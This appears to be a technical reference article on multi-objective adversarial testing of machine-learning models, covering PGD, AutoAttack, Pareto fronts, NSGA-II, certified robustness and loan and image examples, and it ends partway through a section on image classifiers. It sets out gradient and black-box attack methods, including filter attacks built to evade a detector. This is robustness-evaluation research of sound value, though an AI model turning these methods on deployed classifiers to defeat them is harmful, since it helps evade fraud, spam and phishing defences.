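# Multi-objective adversarial testing of machine-learning models

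## Adversarial examples, minimal perturbations and Pareto fronts

Multi-objective adversarial testing is a way of finding inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. A tester alters an ordinary input, checks the model's output, and searches for alterations that score well on several measures at once: how badly the model fails, how small or realistic the change is, and how much computation the search uses. The result is a set of trade-offs between those measures. The practice joins two fields that developed separately, taking its attacks from adversarial machine learning and its methods for handling conflicting goals from multi-objective optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics.

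An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that changes too slight for a person to notice could make image classifiers change their answers. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person. Adversarial examples occupy small regions of the input space that random sampling seldom reaches, so finding them requires optimisation.

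The idea of adversarial examples predates the term. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, Biggio and Roli trace it to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

### Two ways to pose the attack

Let x be the original input, a list of n numbers such as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. Let y be its correct class and f the model. The tester adds a perturbation δ to x, so the altered input is x + δ. The tester cares about both the size of δ and the damage it does. Each of the two standard formulations optimises one of these and fixes the other.

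A minimal-perturbation attack is a search for the smallest change that makes the model fail:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of δ under some distance measure, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version, in which the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and the misclassification condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the targeted attack as more powerful, since an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

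In a fixed-budget attack the tester first sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest size of change the attack may make, and then looks for the worst failure within it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

L is a loss function, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The search uses the loss instead of the error itself because an answer is either right or wrong, which gives the search no gradient to follow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this maximisation the inner step of adversarial training, a method that repeatedly finds the δ with the highest loss and then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss at that point. Most image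 models that resist attacks well have been trained with some form of this method.

Biggio and Roli prefer the fixed-budget attack for judging security. They argue that an attacker who may change an input by a given amount has no reason to stop at the first wrong answer, and will use the whole budget to make the error as confident as possible. They also want the attack repeated at increasing budgets to give a curve of accuracy against the budget ε. They object that minimal perturbations support only a statement about the average change needed to cause an error. That objection holds if the tester reports just the average, but a tester who records the smallest distance for each input can count how many are still classified correctly at any ε. These distances don't show how confident the errors would become under larger perturbations.

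### Measuring the size of a change

Both formulations depend on what ‖δ‖ means. Most work on images uses one of the ℓp measures, which come from a single formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For example, a four-pixel grey image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) can be perturbed by A = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), which changes two pixels a lot, or by B = (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which changes all four moderately.

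| Measure | What it records | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A is the smaller perturbation under ℓ0 and ℓ1, and B is the smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With a budget of 0.3 under ℓ∞ only B is open to the attacker; with a budget of two pixels under ℓ0, only A. (The formula has no value at p = 0, and ℓ0 is a count by convention. In colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes.)

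The choice of distance measure affects how the altered image looks. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ change all the pixels slightly and look like a faint blur, while attacks under ℓ1 change a few pixels heavily and look like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. They don't choose a best one, and they leave the search for a better measure to others. A common setting for small colour photographs is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

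### Projected gradient descent

The best-known method for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack, which means it has access to the model's internals and gradients. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself increases. Under ℓ∞, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction in which the loss rises.
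3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in its own direction, up or down.
4. Project: bring back to the edge any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and if time allows start again from another random point.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) )

On the four-pixel image, let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and suppose the gradient at x is (1.5, −0.2, 0.7, −3.0). The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so the first step leads to (0.24, 0.46, 0.74, 0.36). If the signs stay the same, the third step would put each pixel 0.12 from where it began, but the projection cuts that to 0.1, giving (0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3). The fourth pixel moved no further than the second even though its gradient was fifteen times as large. This makes sense under ℓ∞, because moving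 a second pixel as far as the first doesn't increase the norm. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and would have ended at the same point here. The results differ when the gradient's signs change along the way, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

A search of this kind can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than at some point further away. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD finds.

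### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

The usual summary of a fixed-budget test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack makes the model fail within its limits. Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the model. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack leaves that bound too high. Carlini and Wagner gave an early example with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their three new attacks, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, succeeded against it on every image.

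PGD has the same weakness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute its failures to the fixed step size, which the tester has to guess, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns a probability very close to 1 to the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant can shrink the gradient in this way without changing any decision, so a developer can make PGD fail, even by accident, without making the model any safer.

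Croce and Hein's repair has two parts. The first, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and checks progress at set intervals. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The second is a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct class's raw score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

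They then combined four attacks into a fixed package, AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack, meaning one with access to the model's outputs only, which tries random changes and may query the model 5,000 times.

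An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Two of the models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show why combining different attacks matters. A model by Atzmon and colleagues had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under all four attacks. Against a model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed on every image. The most effective single attack on that model was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and lowered accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

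For 48 of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure.

For one classifier of handwritten digits, a mathematical certificate guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 points. Few models have a certificate that tight, and for the rest a stronger attack could still lower the measured accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest robust accuracy known from any attack. It held more than 120 defended models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used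 it as a testbed. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) wrote that the AutoAttack score had become the gold standard for comparing defences.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

The formulations so far each return one perturbation for a given input. A tester can also leave both quantities free and treat each as an objective, which the search tries to minimise or maximise. Guo and colleagues minimise both the size of δ and the margin by which the correct class still outscores the others. There is then generally no single best answer, because a larger δ may reduce the margin further.

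What remains is a partial ordering. Suppose there are m objectives f₁, …, fₘ, all to be minimised (for one that should be large, minimise its negative). Solution a dominates solution b if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

fᵢ(a) ≤ fᵢ(b) for every i, and fⱼ(a) < fⱼ(b) for some j

The Pareto set consists of all solutions that no other solution dominates, and the Pareto front consists of their objective values. For an image with 3,000 colour values, each member of the Pareto set is a list of 3,000 numbers, while the front for two objectives is a curve or a set of points on a two-dimensional plot. Two perturbations that look very different can share a point on the front if they have the same objective values.

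A small example will do for the rest of the section. Let the first value be the size of the perturbation and the second the model's remaining confidence in the correct class, both scaled to run from 0 to 1 and both to be minimised. There are four candidates:

- P = (0, 1), the unaltered image with confidence intact;
- Q = (0.6, 0.6), a middling change with a middling effect;
- R = (1, 0), the largest change, which removes all confidence;
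- S = (0.7, 0.8).

Q dominates S because it is smaller and does more damage. In every other pair, neither dominates the other, so the front is P, Q and R. The unaltered image is always on such a front, because any change to it has a size greater than zero.

### Three ways to reach a front one point at a time

Ordinary optimisers handle one number, so scalarisation combines several objectives into one, solves that problem, and changes the settings to reach other points of the Pareto front. In *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, Emmerich and Deutz (2018) suggest checking whether any such method's solutions are always on the front, and whether every point of the front can be reached with some setting.

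The simplest method is to minimise a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, with weights chosen by the tester. In practice, Szegedy and colleagues solved their minimal-perturbation problem this way, minimising c‖δ‖ plus the loss for the target class and searching over the constant c. If every weight is above zero, the solution is on the front. Emmerich and Deutz state this result while allowing some weights to be zero, but it can then fail. If size had zero weight, R would tie with a smaller perturbation that did equal damage, and the method might return R even though the smaller one dominates it.

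Weighted sums fall short on the second count. Let the weights be w and 1 − w. Then P scores 1 − w, R scores w, and Q scores 0.6 for every w. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, one of them is always 0.5 or less, so either P or R beats Q. No weighted sum selects Q, though nothing dominates it. Geometrically, Q lies on the far side of the line PR from the origin, and minimising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches a candidate. Because the front bulges outwards here, a tester will find only P and R, however many weights they try.

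Another method optimizes one objective and puts a limit on each of the others. With size limited to 0.7, the candidates left are P, Q and S, and Q wins because its confidence of 0.6 is the lowest of the three. A limit of 0.5 leaves only P, and a limit of 1 admits R, which then wins. Varying the limit therefore reaches the whole front, including its bulges. This is called the ε-constraint method. When the limited objective is the size of δ, ε is the perturbation budget, so a fixed-budget attack is one run of the method. Guo and colleagues trace a model's front by running PGD at a series of budgets, and score the model by the hypervolume, roughly the area under that front. However, the tester must know roughly where the front lies to choose useful limits, and ties can again let in a solution that another one dominates.

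The Tchebycheff method also uses weights, but looks only at the worst weighted shortfall. Let z be the ideal point, made up of the best value of each objective taken separately; here z = (0, 0). The method minimises

max( w₁|f₁ − z₁|, w₂|f₂ − z₂| )

| Solution | Values | Weighted sum, weights 0.5 | Tchebycheff, weights 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
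| R | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, Q has the lowest score, 0.3 against 0.5. It remains the lowest while the weight on size is between 0.375 and 0.625; below that range R is lowest, and above it P is. Emmerich and Deutz show that every point on a front is the minimiser for some choice of weights, provided the tester places the reference point z properly. Ties are a problem here too, and the standard fix is to add a very small multiple of the unweighted sum of the objectives to the score.

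### One generation of NSGA-II

Scalarisation yields one point on the front per run. Evolutionary search can approximate the whole front in a single run. It keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains the better ones. Because it needs only objective values, not gradients, it suits black-box testing. Choosing which candidates to retain is difficult when most of them do not dominate one another. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II, the most widely used solution to this problem. It ranks candidates by dominance and, among candidates of equal rank, favours those in sparse parts of the front.

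Each generation starts with N parents and produces N offspring. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and takes the one with the better rank, or the less crowded one if the ranks are equal. It then recombines two such parents and mutates the result. For image perturbations, recombination might take some pixels of δ from one parent and the rest from the other, and mutation might slightly change a few values at random.

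Next the algorithm pools parents and offspring, so that good parents are not discarded just for being from the older generation, and sorts all 2N candidates by dominance. For each candidate, it counts how many others dominate it and records which ones it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form front 1. The algorithm then sets these aside and subtracts them from the counts of the candidates they dominate. Those whose counts are now zero form front 2, and the process repeats until every candidate is in a front. With M objectives, the computation grows in proportion to MN², while the previous version of the algorithm could need MN³.

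Suppose N = 4, with P, Q, R and S as parents and four offspring T, U, V and W.

| Candidate | Values | Front | Crowding distance | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1) | 1 | infinite | yes |
| T | (0.1, 0.95) | 1 | 0.3 | no |
| U | (0.2, 0.9) | 1 | 0.85 | yes |
| Q | (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 1.7 | yes |
| R | (1, 0) | 1 | infinite | yes |
| S | (0.7, 0.8) | 2 | not needed | no |
| W | (0.8, 0.7) | 2 | not needed | no |
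| V | (0.9, 0.9) | 3 | not needed | no |

The algorithm fills the four places front by front. Front 1 has five members, one too many, so the algorithm uses crowding distance to choose which to drop. For each objective, it divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours on the front by the objective's range, then adds up the results. T sits between P and U, which are 0.2 apart in size and 0.1 apart in confidence, so it scores 0.3. Candidates at the ends of the front score infinity and always stay. T has the lowest score, so it is dropped even though no candidate dominates it, and P, U, Q and R become the next parents. If front 1 had held only three members, all three would have stayed and the fourth place would have gone to a member of front 2.

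The practical difference from a weighted sum is that Q needed no special weights to survive. But the result contains only the best trade-offs among the candidates the search has visited. Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II on artificial problems with known fronts, running populations of 100 for 250 generations. On one problem designed to have many false fronts, NSGA-II settled on a false front and reached the true one only after they made its mutations larger.

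*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) uses NSGA-II's selection in a black-box attack whose candidates are sequences of photo filters modelled on Instagram's. An outer search chooses the filters and their order, and an inner search tunes their strength. The objectives are the attack success rate over a set of images and the rate at which a detector flags the results. The detector, Feature Squeezing, compares a model's output on a picture with its output on a simplified copy. Its detection rate for the attack on test images was below 5%. The search neither minimises nor limits the ℓp norm of the perturbation, since a filter may change every pixel a great deal and still leave a natural-looking photograph.

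### Objectives and constraints

A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet to be valid. Baia and colleagues write the general problem as minimising f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) subject to conditions of the form g(x) ≤ 0 or h(x) = 0. If an attack has a size limit of 0.1, it gains nothing by using only 0.05, because both sizes satisfy the constraint. If size is an objective instead, the smaller change scores better, and the search may trade size against damage.

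The same quantity can be an objective or a constraint, depending on what the tester is willing to trade off. A minimal-perturbation attack seeks the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification, so size is the objective and misclassification is a constraint. A fixed-budget attack instead limits the perturbation's size and optimizes the loss to cause misclassification.

An evolutionary search needs a way to handle constraints, because random variation keeps producing candidates that break them. One option is to worsen the objective values of those candidates with a penalty, but the tester must then choose the size of the penalty. Deb and colleagues avoid this choice by redefining dominance. A candidate that meets all the constraints dominates any candidate that breaks one, and if two candidates both break constraints, the one with the smaller total violation dominates. Two candidates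 that meet all the constraints are compared by ordinary dominance. Many applications have rules that all real inputs obey, such as a loan's monthly payment agreeing with its amount and length, and an altered input is feasible if it obeys all of them. These rules seem like natural constraints, but a tester can also treat the amount of rule-breaking as another objective to minimise.

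## The argument for searching on several objectives, and the objections

The argument for a multi-objective search starts from what happens to a model in use. A small ‖δ‖ matters only as a proxy for something else, such as an input that a person wouldn't question. Real inputs must also satisfy constraints that the norm doesn't capture, and attacks take resources that it doesn't measure. A search for the smallest change also returns only one weakness per input, though the model may have several. Most of these premises come from three position papers, which call for more realistic tests. A Pareto search is only one way to provide them.

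### What a small change stands in for

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice. They found no convincing case. Their paper sorts attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody can detect | none found |
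| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary to a person | a disguise that gets past both guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input that carries a certain content | spam, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated match want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate a visible crop. In the other cases too, an attack can succeed even if the change is noticeable, though a less noticeable change may help the attacker.

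Even where visibility matters, ℓp norms measure it badly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is a large change under any ℓp norm, while two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different from each other. Gilmer and colleagues showed the consequence by attacking the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence available, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels outside a margin around the digit, robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, caused an error after a median of six queries.

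Replacing the norm is difficult because no known function can determine whether a change preserves an image's content, and some of the best similarity measures are neural networks, the same kind of model being tested. Gilmer and colleagues suggest generating adversarial examples ranging from undetectable changes to ones that damage the content. A Pareto front with realism as one of its objectives would do roughly that.

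### Rules and effort

Malware must still work after its author alters it, but Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that the author would also keep the number of altered features small. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) extend the point to whole systems in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Other software usually extracts and transforms the data before a model receives it, so a tester should let an attack set the model's input values freely only if a real attacker could.

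The same paper has evidence on how much effort attackers make. Apruzzese and colleagues studied the logs of a company's phishing detector, which flagged 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of these to collect 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tactics were restyling the company name in a logo (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), and 16 pages left out the company name. None of these tactics requires a gradient, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain how any given page was made. The sample also excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because it would not have flagged them as uncertain.

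Effort is hard to reduce to one number, so a tester who wants to include it as an objective has to decide how to measure it. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners used 320 queries, but the team had two people and finished on the last of 42 days. One person working alone came third with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, apparently by automation that took little human work. Ranking by queries therefore puts first a team that may have worked the longest, although the 42 days overstate its work because it was also waiting to see what its rivals did. In other settings, queries may be the scarce resource. Facebook's first layer of defence against spam, for example, blocks rapid automated requests.

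### One weakness or several

Most defences target a single type of attack, usually changes within an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit. An attacker can switch to another type, such as bending the image slightly, shifting its colours or adding weather effects. This narrow focus is the main complaint of Dai, Xiang and colleagues in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). They cite a benchmark of defences meant to cope with many types of attack, in which the best defence had a robust accuracy of 3.3% against the worst attack.

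Dai and colleagues doubt that one model can resist every current and future attack. They want developers to be able to update a deployed model quickly when a new type of attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes the first defence designed for attack types that arrive one after another. A developer working this way needs to keep finding different weaknesses to repair. A minimal-perturbation attack is poorly suited to this because, if the search works, repeated runs on the same input should all end at the same smallest change.

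A population spread along a front is more likely to be varied. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which tests vision models without using gradients, ranks 50 candidate images per round by dominance on two objectives. In its adversarial attacks, it orders candidates on the same front at random so that the search doesn't settle too early on one type of strategy. But solutions spread along a front differ in their objective values, and two that are far apart may still exploit the same flaw. This step of the argument therefore supports only the claim that a set *may* reveal several weaknesses.

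### A loan application with four candidates

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model scores each applicant's risk of default and accepts those who score below 0.5. One applicant will default whatever the application says, and the model correctly rejects the original version. Any altered version that scores below 0.5 is therefore an adversarial example. The only rule real applications follow is that the monthly payment matches the amount and length of the loan. Rule violation is the fraction by which the stated payment is wrong.

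| Candidate | Change | Model score | Size of change | Rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | states a monthly payment 30% too low | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| B | lengthens the loan and recalculates the payment | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | moves savings and debts between accounts before applying | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | gives a different purpose for the loan | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0 |

A minimal-perturbation attack returns A. The lender's software calculates the payment itself, so A can't occur, and a developer who retrains the model to resist it may gain nothing. Among the feasible candidates, B dominates D because it has a lower score and a smaller change. Neither B nor C dominates the other, and they need different repairs. If the lender accepts only scores below 0.4, it rejects B but still accepts C.

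If the search treats rule violation as another objective, A stays on the front because no other candidate is as small. A drops out only if the rule is a constraint. A simpler search could also have found B and C if the tester had added the rule as a constraint and run fixed-budget attacks at sizes 0.20 and 0.45. With the multi-objective search, the tester does not have to guess those budgets.

D is a harder case for the argument. The search discards D because B dominates it, but D exploits the way the model treats the purpose of a loan, and a repair for B might not fix that. The search can therefore miss a real weakness by discarding dominated candidates, and the section on driver assistance gives evidence that Pareto search does miss failures.

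### Comparable numbers and proofs

Two laboratories that measure robust accuracy under ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255 can compare their figures, but they cannot compare fronts drawn on different objectives in the same way. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on language models needs more of this kind of comparability. They write that limits on the attacker help, because an unlimited attacker can typically get past every defence, and a test with such an attacker is useful mainly for checking that the attack works.

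A fixed limit also permits proofs, like the certificate that put a floor under one digit classifier's robust accuracy. One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input after adding random noise with standard deviation σ, and takes the commonest answer. Suppose that answer wins at least a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up wins at most p₂. Then the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

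r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. (The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the shares are estimates from a sample.) No search can produce a guarantee like this, however many objectives it has.

However, the ranking of defences at a fixed budget can change with the budget chosen. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked published defences at budgets other than the customary one. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. The paper proposes scoring each model across the whole range of perturbation sizes, by how far its robust accuracy falls below the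 best in the pool at each size. This still gives a single comparable number and avoids choosing an ε, but the number depends on which models are in the pool.

Comparisons between attacks have a similar problem. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) deals with transferable attacks, which an attacker builds on one model and uses against another. At equal ε, the more transferable attack may look less stealthy, but it can reach a given success rate with a smaller ε. The paper therefore recommends comparing attacks at the same success rate or the same degree of imperceptibility.

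Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates are also easy to over-interpret. A certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same within some distance of an input, not that the answer is right. An adversarial example can itself be certified, and a classifier that gives the same answer to everything would earn a certificate for every input. Certificates under ℓp norms are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image. Researchers have built separate certificates for some of these changes, so a proof needs an exact description of the allowed changes, but that description doesn't have to be a norm.

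The objection still matters. A tester who needs a guarantee should fix the set of allowed changes and try to prove the guarantee for that set. Fronts can be compared only between tests with the same objectives, and one lender's measure of rule violation may be meaningless for another lender.

### Who chooses the objectives

The tester's choice of objectives can change what the test reports. If the lender's tester leaves out size, C dominates both B and D, and the report lists one feasible weakness. If the tester adds the number of altered fields as an objective, D returns to the front, because it changes one field and B changes two. A developer who wants a short list of problems, or a consultant who wants a long one, can therefore get it by choosing the objectives, without falsifying anything. Adding objectives also makes dominance rarer, and with enough of them nearly every candidate is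 on the front.

The reported error also depends on how results are combined across attacks. Suppose three attacks fool a model on 5%, 10% and 90% of inputs. The average error is 35%, but if an input counts as an error when any attack succeeds, the error is at least 90%. It may be higher still if the attacker can apply all three in sequence to the same input. Dai and colleagues, who define all three measures, consider the last two more realistic for security.

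A measure can also be circular. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe an extreme case in which testers use a language model to judge whether another model's outputs are harmful, and the defence uses the same judge to block outputs. The defence then gets a perfect score by definition.

The usual reply is that the norm and budget in a single-objective test are choices too. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the ℓp version was introduced as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. The best solutions optimised the metric directly, and they seem not to have carried over. This reply shows that the single-objective test has the same fault, but it is a weak defence of searching on several objectives. A better defence is that testers can limit the abuse.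 Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to name at least one real system that the rules fit. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for a statement of what the attacker knows and can do at every component, with costs for both sides. Objectives are harder to manipulate if testers derive them from such a description and fix them before the search begins.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm by itself instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity into one score, which supports keeping objectives separate. But they also want each objective to be simple enough to measure reliably, and realism often isn't.

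### Searches that fail

A weak search can make a model look robust, as AutoAttack's results on published defences showed, and this is a serious problem even when the search has only one objective. Rando and colleagues write that even robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be less robust than first reported. AutoAttack, the standard test, can also be improved on. An ensemble of minimal-perturbation attacks chosen by Scionis and colleagues matched or beat it on 12 of 13 defences under ℓ2 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

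Adding objectives makes the search harder and its failures harder to see. A computed front may be accurate at one end and far from the true front at the other, and the plot wouldn't show the difference. Some checks from ordinary attacks still apply. Gilmer and colleagues warn of "hardness inversion", where a model appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker, a sign that the test is incomplete. Schwinn and colleagues mention checking that more computation gives better attacks. Similarly, a longer search, or one with looser rules, should find trade-offs at least as good as those from the original search. Passing these checks doesn't show that the front is complete.

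The weaknesses a search does find are much more certain, because anyone can run the lender's model on B and see that it accepts the application, whatever method produced B. A front therefore supports the claim that a model has at least these weaknesses, but not that it has no others. Rando and colleagues accept research of this kind when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if the problem is loosely defined. For measuring scientific progress, they prefer narrow, formal problems such as ℓp perturbations. By that standard, multi-objective search is better suited to examining a particular system than to ranking defences.

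### Whether the model needs defending at all

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models. They compare the cost of errors with and without one. Let q be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust version gives up, and s the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and their formula has the robust model failing on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

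cₐ · s · (q − z) = cₙ · (1 − s) · z

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = s · q. If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth having. The threshold is higher still when training is counted, since robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for real image classifiers, in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. They add that a defence which lowers ordinary accuracy helps the simplest attacker, who submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong.

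The result depends heavily on the costs. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example can give up about 8.7 points of accuracy before it stops being worthwhile. Raff and colleagues give loans as one example of unequal costs, because a lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower through the courts, while a fraudster may have moved it out of reach. They name banks, governments and companies that supply models to other businesses as the main exceptions to their advice. They also expect the balance to shift as firms improve their ordinary security, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

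They argue mainly against paying for robust models, and a firm can test a model without making it robust. For example, it might respond to candidate B by having an employee review applications for unusually long loans. The formula also needs an estimate of s, which no adversarial search can supply; Raff and colleagues suggest bounding it by auditing a random sample of predictions. A search with cost among its objectives can show how little a successful attack would cost, and Apruzzese and colleagues treat that cost and the attacker's likely gain as determining whether anyone will try.

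## Image classifiers: how many pixels change and by how much

Gradient attacks on image classifiers typically change nearly every pixel by a small amount, but Su, Vargas and Sakurai showed in 2017 that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough. In *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020) used a black-box attack to look for adversarial examples between these extremes. They had presented the work at a conference in 2019, and believed it was the first attack to keep its objectives separate instead of adding them into one number. Baia and colleagues credit the idea to this paper and to a 2019 paper by Deng, Zhang and Wang.

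### Three formulations

Let p(x + δ) be the model's confidence in the correct class. Suzuki and colleagues set out three problems:

1. Minimise p(x + δ) and ‖δ‖.
2. Minimise ‖δ‖₀ and ‖δ‖₁, subject to p(x + δ) < T for a chosen threshold T.
3. Minimise the mean of p over a range of rotations of the altered image, the standard deviation of p over the same rotations, and ‖δ‖.

Problem 1 is the basic trade-off between the damage and the size of the change. Problem 2 makes the damage a constraint and trades off the number of changed pixels against the total amount of change. Problem 3 is for attacks that must still work when the picture is tilted.

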